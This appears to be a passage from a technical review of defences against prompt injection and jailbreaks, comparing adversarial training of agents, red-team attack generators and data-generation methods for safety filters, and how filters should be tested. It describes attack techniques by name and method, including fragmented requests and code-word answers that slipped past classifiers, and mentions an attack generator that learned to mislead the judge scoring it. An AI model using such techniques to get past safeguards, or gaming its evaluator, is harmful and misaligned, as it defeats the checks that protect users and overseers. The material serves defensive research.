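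Repetition explains why PISmith's extra attacks added little, but not why RL-Hammer's collection, which was also repetitive, did better. Its few techniques may have been closer to those in the test. Training on equal numbers of attacks from each generator would remove the difference in size, and varying the number of techniques within one generator's output would test the effect of repetition more directly.

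A larger sample can add variety if the generator occasionally tries something else. If a technique makes up a share *p* of a generator's output, the chance that *n* independent attacks include it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A technique used once in 1,000 attacks has a 98.6% chance of appearing at least once in a collection of 4,282 attacks, and a 99.9% chance in a collection of 7,132. For a technique used once in 100,000 attacks, the chance rises only from 4% to 7%, so the bigger collection adds little in either case. Rare techniques also have little influence on training, since the one-in-1,000 technique would supply about seven of the 7,132 examples.

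### RETA's pilot experiment

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, an earlier study from the same three universities. They also trained Qwen3-4B, using 560 training cases, and their hard test had 40 tasks. The two studies don't confirm each other independently because they share universities and a model.

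A pilot experiment trained a model on attacks made from fixed templates and on attacks that RL-Hammer had generated against that model. The generated attacks clustered around two of AgentDojo's templates. The success rate of another family of attacks, taken from InjecAgent, rose from 25.7% (108 of 420 test cases) before any adversarial training to 30.7% (129 of 420) afterwards. The rise could be chance, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the generated attacks from that of the template attacks.

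The table shows a different result for the average over five supposedly unseen families. "Genetic search" is an attack that repeatedly revises an injection in response to the agent's behaviour.

| Training | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of unseen fixed attacks | Success of genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| Fixed and generated attacks | 49.5% | 19.6% | 40.0% |
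| The same approach, with reasoning about the user's task | 54.6% | 4.2% | 27.5% |

On average, training on a narrow set of attacks seems to have helped against attacks outside it. But the five test families include the two templates that RL-Hammer's attacks clustered around, so a large improvement on those two could account for the whole average gain, even if nothing the model learned transferred to the other three.

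The last row suggests that what a model learns from each attack also matters. In that version, the model learned to explain, before acting, whether its next step followed from the user's request. The fixed attacks' average success rate fell by another 15 percentage points, and the model regained some of the usefulness it had lost on ordinary tasks.

### Paying an attacker to find new techniques

RETA, the full defence that He, Wang and colleagues later built, rewards its attack generator for trying techniques it hasn't yet explored. To recognise them, RETA keeps a dictionary of 32 strategies, such as claiming that the user's task is finished or presenting the attacker's request as an item on a to-do list.

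Whenever the generator writes an injection, a language model describes the strategy in it. The software turns this description into an embedding *x* and tries to reconstruct it from a few dictionary entries by solving

min_*z* ½‖*x* − *Vz*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

The columns of *V* are the embeddings of the entries, and *z* gives each entry a weight. The first term measures the error in the reconstruction. The second penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so that the explanation uses only a few entries. A judge model then reads the five entries with the largest weights and gives a score *s*, from 1 to 5, for how fully they explain the new attack. The diversity reward is

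*r* = 1 − (*s* − 1)/4

An attack that the dictionary explains completely gets no reward, while one with a score of 2 gets a reward of 0.75. Every 50 training steps, the software rebuilds the dictionary to include any successful attacks that scored 1 or 2, so a strategy that got a high reward when new gets much less later.

Comparing descriptions avoids one weakness of comparing embeddings of the attacks themselves, since adding an irrelevant question to the start of an attack shouldn't change a good description of its strategy. The method still depends on the models that write and judge the descriptions, and an attacker could learn to mislead them, as RL-Hammer learned to mislead the judge that scored how varied its attacks were.

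He, Wang and colleagues ran RL-Hammer with and without the new reward and trained a new defender on the attacks from each 50-step phase. Without the reward, the attacks became easier to explain using strategies from the pilot experiment, and the success rate of ChatInject, an attack not used in training, rose from 20% against the first defender to 25% against the last. With the reward, the attacks became harder to explain, and ChatInject's success rate fell from 50% to 20%.

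The opposite trends fit the theory, but the practical gain was small. The last defender trained with the reward was only as strong as the first one trained without it. The defenders trained with the reward appeared to improve mostly because the first of them was weak, and two sequences of five defenders are too few to tell whether that weak start was typical.

PIPETTE, the system from the November study, also sorts attacks by technique, but gives the extra reward only when a working attack uses a technique that the generator hasn't found before. RETA scores novelty separately from success, so an unusual attack that fails can still earn the diversity reward. PIPETTE's rule removes the incentive to produce such failures, though it may also make the generator less likely to develop an idea that needs several attempts to work.

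### How much of the improvement comes from variety?

Both full systems performed well. According to Zorz, ready-made attacks in AgentDojo succeeded on average in less than 0.5% of attempts against PIPETTE's two small models. Attackers that revised their injections about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks across three models. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% before training, so it hadn't become safer by refusing them.

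RETA reduced the average success rate of six adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B from 32.1% to 2.9%. The rate was 12.5% for MetaSecAlign, an existing model trained to resist injections. However, RETA completed the user's task in only 56% of runs under these attacks, compared with 69% for MetaSecAlign. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rates were much closer, at 3.75% for RETA (nine hijackings) and 5% for MetaSecAlign (twelve).

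Neither system's overall result isolates the effect of variety, because both also train the agent to check its actions against the user's request. He, Wang and colleagues come closer by changing one part at a time. When they trained a defender only on fixed templates, 26.0% of unseen fixed attacks and 50.0% of genetic-search attacks still succeeded. Training on RETA's generated attacks instead, with the same general method of reinforcement learning, lowered these rates to 4.2% and 17.5%. However, the generated collection differed from the templates in size and origin as well as variety. A better comparison would have used a second collection generated without the diversity reward and cut to the same size.

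The defender trained on generated attacks has exactly the same averages on unseen attacks as the pilot model trained with reasoning. For both, 4.19% of attacks succeeded and the model completed 51.2% of user tasks. The two models differ on other tests, so the identical averages need checking, as they could be a coincidence or a copying error.

### Fixed requests and several jailbreak techniques

Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *TRIDENT*, using jailbreaks instead of injections. They made three disguised versions of the same set of harmful requests. The first put every request in the past tense. The second used ReNeLLM, a method that nests a request inside another task. The third spread the requests over six techniques: those two plus ciphers, computer code, translation into less common languages, and an assigned persona. For each version, they trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B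 to give safe answers, then measured how often attacks drew an extremely harmful answer.

| Test | Before training | Past tense only | ReNeLLM only | Six techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 19% | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| XSTest, rewritten in the past tense | 41% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| AdvBench, with an assigned persona | 44% | 49% | 36% | 9% |
| StrongREJECT | 25% | 17% | 18% | 9% |
| SC-Safety, in Chinese | 35% | 23% | 8% | 8% |
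| DAN | 49% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| JailBreakV | 45% | 28% | 24% | 19% |

The mixed version did best or tied for best on every test. It beat the past-tense version against past-tense attacks, although only some of its examples used the past tense. Replacing some examples of one technique with examples of others can therefore improve resistance to the original technique. Perhaps the model is less able to rely on recognising one disguise and has to learn more about the request.

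The AdvBench result exaggerates how well training on varied attacks prepares a model for new ones, because the mixed version had trained on personas and the other two had not. DAN and JailBreakV are collections of jailbreaks that Wu and colleagues didn't build from their six techniques. On these tests, the mixed version beat the version trained on ReNeLLM alone by only five or six percentage points. Training on ReNeLLM alone had already cut the attack success rate nearly in half. Training a model on a single technique can therefore help it resist other kinds of attack, but the choice of technique matters, because past-tense training did nothing to stop the persona attacks.

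Varied wording also helped. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained models on three sets of 3,000 harmful requests that used no jailbreak techniques. Training on the original requests lowered the success rate on AdvBench from 31% to 14%. The rate fell only to 27% with requests rewritten in simpler language, and to 23% with requests chosen for their similar wording. The rewriting may have changed more than vocabulary, and requests with similar wording probably share topics too, so wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, the experiment is a reason to keep some paraphrases.

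### When a small or narrow set is enough

A model may need few examples if it learns a useful procedure from them. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) describes training a model to work out an answer and check its safety before replying. Training Qwen2.5-7B on 500 examples, sampled from a dataset of about 80,000, gave strong protection against jailbreaks. The full dataset covers several jailbreak methods, so even this small sample could be varied.

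The researchers also trained a version on 63,000 examples from WildJailbreak alone, leaving out those made with three other attack methods. It still resisted jailbreaks well, which they take as evidence that the checking procedure works whatever kinds of jailbreak appear in training. Training on the full dataset gave better protection against two unseen methods, TAP and ReNeLLM. The full dataset was also about a quarter larger, but 500 examples had been enough for strong results, so the improvement more plausibly comes from the added methods than from the extra examples.

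OpenAI's GPT-Red is better evidence for scale. OpenAI trained this attacker with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, it failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

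The 0.05% figure measures resistance to the generator that supplied the training attacks, so it is weak evidence of resistance to other attackers. The benchmark result is more persuasive, although other changes between the two models may have contributed. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack that inserts fake reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

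This is consistent with the PISmith result because OpenAI increased variety along with volume. GPT-Red had to beat many different defenders in many settings, and the defenders kept improving. More computing power is likely to help when training keeps forcing the attacker to change its methods, but using it to collect more output from an attacker that has settled on one method is much less promising.

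### Gaps that developers have found

Training data can lack variety in its settings as well as in its techniques. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that nearly all of Claude 4's training environments for harmlessness were chats without tools. Adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts substantially reduced harmful behaviour by agents, even though the user requests stayed the same and the tools were no help in answering them. Anthropic was studying agents that misbehave without being attacked, so the result applies to prompt injection only by analogy. It suggests that training on the same payload in an email, a web page and a database record could strengthen a defence more than training on three paraphrases of it in a chat.

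Results also differed widely between settings in Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with additional safeguards. The model did much worse in a browser, where professional red-teamers attacked it in 129 web environments kept out of training. The two tests used different attackers, so unfamiliar settings may not be the only cause of the gap.

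### Do these results apply to filters?

The case against training on repetitive attacks is at least as strong for filters as for agents. Extra examples of familiar attacks did not measurably improve Akhi's filter on unfamiliar kinds, but 24 examples of the missing kinds improved it a great deal. PIGuard's detection rate also rose after Li and Liu added a few hundred attacks in neglected formats. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the number of techniques, but both concern filters directly and fit the view that a few examples of a missing kind of attack can help more than thousands of familiar ones.

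Filters may also depend more than agents do on variety in the attacks they are trained on. An agent trained to check its actions can compare them with the user's request, which the attacker can't rewrite. However an attacker disguises an order to send money, the agent can still check whether the user asked for the payment. A filter that reads only the tool output can't make that comparison, so it has to recognise the disguise or some other sign of an attack.

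Tests by He, Wang and colleagues support this reasoning. PIGuard reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B from 33.3% to 3.3%. Against six adaptive attacks, the average success rate was 33.8% with PIGuard and 32.1% with no defence. With Meta's Prompt Guard, the rates were 10.3% for fixed attacks and 27.9% for adaptive ones. The adaptive tests used only the 40 vulnerable tasks, but the success rate against the unprotected model was about the same in both tests, so task difficulty doesn't explain why PIGuard's advantage disappeared.

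Government red-teamers from the United States and Britain used prompt injections to expose similar gaps in early versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which are separate filters. Anthropic used their findings to strengthen the classifiers. This shows that outside testers can find attacks that a developer's training missed, but it doesn't show how much generated data Anthropic would have needed to find the same weaknesses.

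The numerical results are less likely to carry over to filters. PISmith and RL-Hammer selected attacks for hijacking Qwen3-4B, not for getting past a filter. An attack can hijack the model even if it contains an obvious phrase that any filter would catch, and training a filter on thousands of such attacks would improve it little. A collection that produced a weak defence when used to train an agent might work better for training a filter, or the reverse, because agents and filters learn from different features of the text.

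Filters have a further problem with quantity, because adding attacks can raise the detection rate without teaching the filter anything. For an ideal classifier that outputs the probability of an attack,

odds of attack = (*N*ₐ / *N*ₕ) × (*P*(*x* | attack) / *P*(*x* | harmless))

where *N*ₐ and *N*ₕ are the numbers of attacks and harmless texts in training, and *x* is the text being scored. Suppose a developer increases the attacks from 4,282 to 7,132 by adding more of the same kind, and leaves the harmless texts unchanged. The odds for every text rise by a factor of 1.67. A text that previously scored 0.40 now scores 0.53, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 starts to flag it, whether it is an attack or a harmless email. The detection rate and the false-positive rate can both rise, but the order of the scores stays the same. Comparing the two filters at the same false-positive rate would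 show no improvement.

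## How can a filter's training data be made more varied?

To improve a filter and not just its scores, a developer has to identify which kinds of attack are missing from its training data and then produce them. Developers use six main methods, often in combination, but researchers have tried some of them only on chat models and agents.

| Method | Tested on | Evidence that variety itself helps a filter |
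|---|---|---|
| Writing examples for every cell of a grid | Filters | None, because the results come from complete systems |
| Searching for the best attack in each cell | Chat models and agents | None |
| Rewarding an attacker for novelty | Chat models and agents | None |
| Writing data from a list of rules and augmenting it | Filters | More kinds of augmentation generally improved detection |
| Varying input forms and harmless examples | Filters | Adding harmless categories improved detection |
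| Retraining on confirmed mistakes | Filters | Some, mainly for variants of known jailbreaks |

### Spreading examples over a grid

A developer might list 6 attack techniques, 10 attacker goals and 5 types of carrier text, which gives 300 combinations. One combination might be a false claim of authority in an email, used to get a payment. Ordinary code picks a combination, a language model writes an attack for it, and a second model checks that the attack matches the combination and has the right label.

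The next table compares a set of 3,000 examples spread evenly across the cells with a set of the same size in which 80% of the examples fall in ten cells. It assumes that those ten cells combine one technique and one type of carrier text with each of the ten goals.

| | Spread evenly | 80% in ten cells |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in each of the ten cells | 10 | 240 |
| Average in each of the other 290 cells | 10 | 2.1 |
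| Examples of the most common technique | 500 | about 2,483 |
| Examples of each other technique | 500 | about 103 |
| Effective number of cells, from entropy | 300 | 32 |

Both sets cover all six techniques, so counting techniques would not show the difference between them. If the 600 examples outside the ten cells are spread at random over the other cells, about 37 cells will have none. Moving 230 examples out of each crowded cell would probably do little harm, since two dozen examples of a missing kind were enough to change Akhi's filter greatly.

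Filling every cell evenly can still take many attempts. Suppose a usable attack takes two attempts in 290 of the cells but 100 attempts in the other ten. At ten attacks per cell, filling the 290 cells takes 5,800 attempts, and filling the other ten takes 10,000. The developer also has to decide whether real attackers are likely to use those ten combinations.

In October 2026, Rajesh Khanna Bolloju presented a filter that his team began building with no attacks to learn from. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal* describes how the team generated attacks over a grid of goals and framings and had an automated judge check the labels. The filter predicts the goal and the framing as well as whether a prompt is harmful. The description gives no figures.

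*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how the company Astroware built a filter for user prompts. The developers divided 46 written policies into 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory has up to 27 versions, which combine three kinds of request (such as role-play), three levels of detail and three formats. Further steps add jailbreak framings and encodings. The final dataset has 1.26 million texts, about 35% of them harmful. Training on two high-end graphics processors took 8 hours for the version with 0.8 billion parameters and 31 hours for the one with 4 billion.

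The smaller version had an average F1 score of 90.9 out of 100 on seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best rival. To make the generated prompts sound more natural, however, the developers imitated real ones, including the training portions of WildGuard, ToxicChat and two versions of Aegis. Four of the seven benchmarks come from those collections, so the filter had trained on imitations of similar prompts. Its biggest leads over the best rival were on ToxicChat (7.9 points) and WildGuard (7.0), compared with 2.7 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which isn't among the listed sources. Familiarity can't explain all the results, because the filter trailed several rivals on the first version of Aegis. The developers also did not train a version without the grid, so it's unclear how much the grid contributed to the scores.

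### Keeping the best attack in each cell

Quality-diversity search fills a grid by improving attacks instead of writing each one from scratch. If *d*(*x*) is the cell that attack *x* belongs to and *f*(*x*) measures how well it works, the search looks for

*x*_z = argmax *f*(*x*), subject to *d*(*x*) = *z*

for every cell *z*. An attack competes only with others in its own cell, so one very successful technique can't displace the rest.

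*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to jailbreaks, using a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. At each step, the software picks an existing prompt and a different target cell, and a language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell. The software discards rewrites whose wording is too close to the original. A judge then compares the chat model's responses to the new prompt and to the one already in the cell, and the software keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful response. This search outperformed versions that wrote every prompt from scratch or modified prompts only within their own cells, so an attack from one cell can be a useful starting point for another.

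After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the 100 prompts worked against two Llama models. Fine-tuning a chat model on such prompts also made it more resistant to later attacks. But 100 prompts is a small training set for a filter. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps many prompts in each grid cell, which produced 10,418 unique prompts against one model instead of 100. It took 1.45 hours, compared with 13.5 for a rival method. The extra prompts give a filter more examples of each style, but they can't add styles missing from the grid.

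The search doesn't always cover more of the grid than simpler methods. In *Manifold of Failure* (2026), it reached 63.0% of the cells on Llama-3-8B, while PAIR, a method that repeatedly refines an attack, reached 61.4%. On GPT-OSS-20B, the search reached only 36.3% of the cells and PAIR reached 63.2%, but the search found serious failures in 146 cells, twice as many as PAIR's 73.

The choice of grid matters as much as the search. He and colleagues based theirs on the length and measured diversity of the injections, so filling it doesn't guarantee a range of techniques. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), which concerns models that grade reasoning, warns that a full grid shows coverage only of the features its designers chose. *T-MAP* (2026), which extends the method to agents, therefore also compares the attacks' wording, meaning and resulting actions.

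These studies reward prompts only for making a model misbehave, so using their search to train a filter would require a different measure of success. The filter's developer would learn more from attacks that both work on the model and get past the current filter, but none of these studies trained a filter on attacks selected this way.

### Rewarding novelty

Another approach is to train an attacking model and give it extra reward for trying something new. In 2024, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI first had a language model write many attack goals, each with its own test of success. They then trained an attacker that could see its earlier attempts at a goal and received more reward for succeeding in a different way. Separating the steps meant the attacker didn't have to discover varied goals and techniques at the same time.

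Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, describe two other approaches. One rewards an attacker for prompts that differ from its earlier ones in wording or embedding. The other trains the attacker to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so two prompts with equal rewards should be equally common. Neither approach directly rewards the attacker for using a new style of attack.

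Wang and colleagues' method assigns each attack a risk category and a style, and rewards the attacker for matching both. It trains several attackers, which can specialise in different parts of this grid of categories and styles, and stores the best attacks from each cell for further training. Wang and colleagues report that this improved coverage by 27.63% over the best earlier methods. But they measured coverage on the kind of grid that the reward uses, so part of the gain may come from training attackers on nearly the same measure. PIPETTE and RETA, which harden agents, also reward new techniques or strategies.

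An attacker model rewarded for novelty can find techniques that nobody put on a list, which a fixed grid can't do. This method takes more compute, though, because the developer has to train at least one attacker and run a target model and a judge on every attempt. No published experiment has compared a filter trained on attacks generated with a novelty reward to one trained on the same number of attacks generated without it.

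### Writing data from a list of rules

Anthropic has tested a simpler method on filters much more thoroughly. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless categories written in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining school chemistry. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category, and another model removes accidental refusals.

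Software then varies the texts by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt and adding jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination. Some versions of the system are also trained on attacks that a model wrote from descriptions of known techniques. Anthropic trains one filter on the user's input and another on the model's output, and adds a large pool of ordinary harmless text to the training data.

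The first version was robust, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical. Anthropic estimates that participants in a bounty programme spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it, and none found a single strategy that drew detailed answers to all ten test questions. An improved version focused on chemical weapons blocked over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the chat model alone. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. The held-out attempts used jailbreak methods or text changes that were absent from the augmentation, so they were a better test than a random split. However, they all targeted the same ten questions, and the attackers could not adapt them to this version.

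Sharma and colleagues also varied the number of augmentation methods while training on a quarter of the usual amount of text. Using more methods generally improved detection at a fixed false-positive rate. This is the most direct evidence that variety helps a filter, because the improvement didn't come from extra text or a lower threshold. Larger training sets also helped substantially.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two kinds of attack that could get past the earlier design despite its varied training data. One scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, and the other makes the model answer in code words that look innocent unless they are read with the question. They responded mainly by changing the filters rather than the data. Their "exchange" classifier reads the answer together with the question. The final system runs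 a probe that needs little compute on all traffic and sends only about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

| System | Computing cost, earlier design = 100 | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt for the comparison | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
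| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, and this reduction is better established than the gain in robustness. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours. At the earlier design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average. If discoveries were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time at that rate.

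The experiments also suggest that combining different types of filter can make up for some gaps in the training data. The probe and the larger classifier learned from the same kind of data, but they worked better together than either did alone, and their scores were less alike than those of two ordinary classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues list better training data as future work, including more attacks from automated red teaming.

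### Harmless text in the same forms

If a developer adds encoded attacks but no harmless encoded text, the filter can learn to treat all encoded text as hostile, as Akhi's did. Suppose 30% of the attacks in training are encoded, but only 1% of the harmless texts. Encoding then multiplies the odds that a text is an attack by 30. If the developer encodes 30% of both, the factor is 1, and encoding alone doesn't help the filter tell attacks from harmless texts. The same applies to JSON, role-play, tables and emails. Equalising the rates removes a useful clue if attackers really do use a form more often than ordinary users.

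HaloGuard's developers pair harmful subcategories with harmless versions that keep the topic and much of the vocabulary but change the purpose. For example, a request for help with arson might become one about analysing a fire investigator's report. The developers also apply the same framings and encodings to harmful and harmless texts.

When they earlier translated only the harmful texts, the filter treated non-Latin writing as a sign of danger and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. They now translate both harmful and harmless texts into dozens of languages, but this only partly solved the problem. In a multilingual test, the smaller filter flagged 62.7% of harmless prompts in Southeast Asian languages and 68.5% in Indic languages, compared with 22.1% in English.

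The developers' figures don't support their explanation that this is partly due to a shortage of harmful examples in the two worst groups. Harmful texts make up 28.7% of the Indic training data, compared with 26.7% of the European and Semitic data, where the filter flagged only 16.2% of harmless prompts. Equal treatment during generation evidently doesn't guarantee equal error rates, so a developer needs to measure false positives separately for each language and format.

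Adding harmless categories to the training data can also help a filter catch attacks. When Sharma and colleagues added texts generated from their list of harmless categories, robustness rose by more than 40% over a filter that already had a pool of ordinary harmless text. They set thresholds by the false-positive rate, so a filter that gives harmless texts lower scores can use a lower threshold and catch more attacks.

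However, harmless examples can be too similar to attacks. Anthropic left texts from automated red teaming out of its improved filter's training data because some of the supposedly harmless ones resembled the forbidden categories, which made the labels unreliable. HaloGuard's method depends on close pairs, so it works only if the two texts clearly differ in purpose. Its developers try to ensure this by giving each harmless text a specific legitimate purpose, such as legal analysis, and forbidding practical instructions.

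Even well-funded filters still wrongly flag difficult harmless text. Anthropic's improved version flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger filters generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, so more varied data may require a larger model, which costs more to run.

For prompt injections, a matched set would include harmless emails, web pages and tool outputs in the same formats as the attacks. The HaloGuard and Anthropic experiments provide little evidence about this because they tested harmful requests in chats. In *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) trained filters to detect injections and jailbreaks on 120,021 texts, 63% of them harmless. They combined public datasets with automated variations and borderline cases written by people. On their own benchmark,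 their best overall design missed 8.7% of attacks and flagged 1.9% of harmless texts. On a small BIPIA test, it missed 13.4% of attacks and flagged 13 of 58 harmless texts (22.4%). Even that result may be too favourable, because the training data drew on PIGuard's dataset, which contains BIPIA material. Datta and Rajasekar compared filter designs, not training sets, so they could not measure the effect of the added variety.

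### Wrong labels and attacks that don't work

Unusual examples are harder to check. HaloGuard's judge can't decode encoded text, so the developers skip that check for batches containing encoded examples. A translation model once refused a request in Swahili, and the refusal entered the data labeled as harmless because the detector looked for English phrases. In a test with Amharic, the model checking the translations rejected 29 of 30 harmful texts that manual review found accurate. The developers then turned that check off for several African languages and relied on simpler checks.

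Even in English, judges make mistakes. Samvelyan and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about whether a response was unsafe in 81% of 100 cases, while people agreed with one another in 83%. If a judge also disagreed with a person on 19% of a filter's training examples, they would differ on about 570 of the 3,000 labels in the grid. Simpler judges can be worse. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) describes one that looks for refusal phrases, such as apologies, and acknowledges that it may misjudge responses that comply only in part.

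Some new attacks are also too strange to work. For example, an encoded payload does no harm if the protected model can't read it, so training the filter on it wastes part of the budget. Sharma and colleagues recommend keeping only attacks that succeed against a model without safety training, and warn that poor examples can make a filter worse.

A developer shouldn't remove every attack that weakens the model. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA from 74% to 49%, and the other cut it to 32%. A model that scores 49% is still fairly capable, and another attacker might find a version that lowers accuracy less.

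Examples can pass all these checks and still share a generator's quirks. A detail like the made-up domain in Pinjari and Saint-Germain's data could recur in all 300 cells even if every example had the right technique, goal and label. HaloGuard's developers try to prevent this by imitating real prompts and rewriting some texts in a different voice. Using several generators would also help, provided each one writes both attacks and harmless texts. Otherwise the filter could learn to recognise the generator instead of the attack.

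### Retraining on confirmed mistakes

A filter's own errors can show which cells need more examples. Bolloju's team runs attacking agents against the live filter and collects the attacks it misses and the legitimate prompts it wrongly blocks. The team checks these cases and retrains the filter, but releases the new version only if it still catches enough attacks and keeps false positives within a set limit. In preliminary experiments, Anthropic reduced false positives through a similar process, adding harmless categories that an earlier filter had often refused.

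Confirming the mistakes before retraining on them takes work but is essential. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their filter disagreed with benchmark labels, and concluded that the benchmark was wrong in 51.5% of them. Among the apparent misses, where the filter passed a prompt labelled harmful, the figure was 77%. One of the prompts labelled harmful asked for a joke about men. The developers judged these cases by their own rules, and another company might judge some of them differently. But retraining on every apparent miss would have taught the filter to flag many prompts that the developers consider harmless.

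Retraining can also make the original grid uneven. If an attacking agent finds one weakness and exploits it a thousand times, adding every success to the training data puts a thousand examples in one cell. HaloGuard's developers already limit each subcategory to eight examples per translated language, and a similar limit on confirmed misses would keep one technique from dominating the data.

The HaloGuard team plans to repeat the process every week, with four days for outsiders to submit attacks and three for retraining. Submissions that closely resemble earlier ones don't count, and contributors earn more for novel attacks. For attacks meant to steal a secret, the software checks whether the agent revealed the exact text planted in its environment, so an invented password doesn't count as a success. The team has not yet published results showing whether successive versions become harder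 to beat.

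## How should a filter be tested before anyone relies on it?

A developer who retrains a filter every week needs to know whether the new version is better, and an operator who buys one needs to know how far to trust the maker's score. Both can use the same test procedure. The order of its steps matters because no later step can fix a test set that overlaps with the training data.

### Remove near-duplicates and split by template

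Akhi's filter scored 100% on a random split in which most test prompts shared their opening words with a training prompt. Removing near-duplicates before splitting the data prevents the most obvious overlap. It can also reveal texts that one public dataset labels as attacks and another as harmless, so the labels can be corrected.

If a developer writes ten paraphrases of each attack and shuffles everything before splitting it into training and test data, almost every test attack will have another version of itself in the training data. Shire and Kim avoided this by keeping each source text and all its paraphrases and disguised versions on the same side of the split.

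Developers can group attacks they generated themselves by template, but they need software to group attacks collected elsewhere. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, describe how the company Constellation Network tests its own filter. They link two texts if the Jaccard similarity of their five-character sequences is about 0.8 or higher, and treat each chain of linked texts as one group.

Goehausen and Sousa then run five-fold cross-validation twice on 12,111 texts from 16 public datasets, once shuffling individual texts and once keeping each group in a single fold. The difference,

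Δ*F*₁ = *F*₁(shuffled) − *F*₁(grouped)

estimates how much the filter gains from having seen near-copies of its test texts. Any developer could copy this check cheaply. But Goehausen and Sousa don't publish the difference they found, and their main scores come from the shuffled version, so the preprint provides no evidence about how much near-duplicates inflate a score. A small difference wouldn't settle the question anyway, because the method misses thorough paraphrases and translations. It would probably have separated the two documents in Rai's data that shared a template but few phrases.

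Splitting the test set further can show why the score falls. *The Model's Tell* (2026), a paper on attempts to extract protected text from a model, uses four test sets. One resembles the training data, one combines familiar attack templates with new content, one combines new templates with familiar content, and one combines new templates with new content. If detection falls only when the templates are new, the developer needs more templates, and collecting more documents won't help.

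Even with grouping, a filter still needs to be tested on a dataset left out of training, or on the agent's own tool outputs, where Liu found large differences between filters. Shire and Kim split their data carefully, but their filter still flagged about a third of the difficult public prompts.

Some of the test data should also be private. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a base model that was given one benchmark problem and wrote out the next four in order, including their solutions and a typo from the original. Goehausen and Sousa think well-known injection datasets are almost certainly in the training data of any modern model someone might build a filter on. Attacks written after that model's training ended avoid this problem, as long as the developer doesn't publish them.

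### Fix one threshold before testing

The developer next chooses a false-positive rate that users could tolerate and finds the threshold that produces it. Jacob and colleagues did this for PromptShield by recording the filter's scores, calculating both error rates at many thresholds, and interpolating to get within a quarter of the target. The table shows the detection rates on their benchmark.

| Filter | 1% false positives | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
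|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| PIGuard | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Meta's original Prompt Guard | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |

The zero means that no usable threshold gave so few false alarms. Default thresholds are a poor guide. At a threshold of 0.5, Prompt Guard flagged 2.9% of harmless texts, and Jacob and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to bring that close to 1%. An operator should set the threshold using harmless texts from the application, not the test data, and then keep it fixed.

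Choosing the threshold with the best F1 score is less reliable. When Shire and Kim trained the same filter five times, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the F1 score on the main test hardly changed. Presumably the filter gave most of the test texts a score close to 0 or 1, so any threshold between those extremes produced a similar F1. On other text, the choice of threshold can greatly affect how many false alarms the filter raises.

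A high F1 score can obscure a filter's false-positive rate. Goehausen and Sousa's filter had a false-positive rate of 4.2% at its best F1 score, 98.7%. Limiting false positives to 1% lowered F1 to 97.4% and detection from 98.9% to 95.4%, which many operators would consider a good trade. F1 scores also run high on this collection because about 73% of the texts are attacks, judging by the published baseline. A filter that flagged every text would have an F1 score of 84%.

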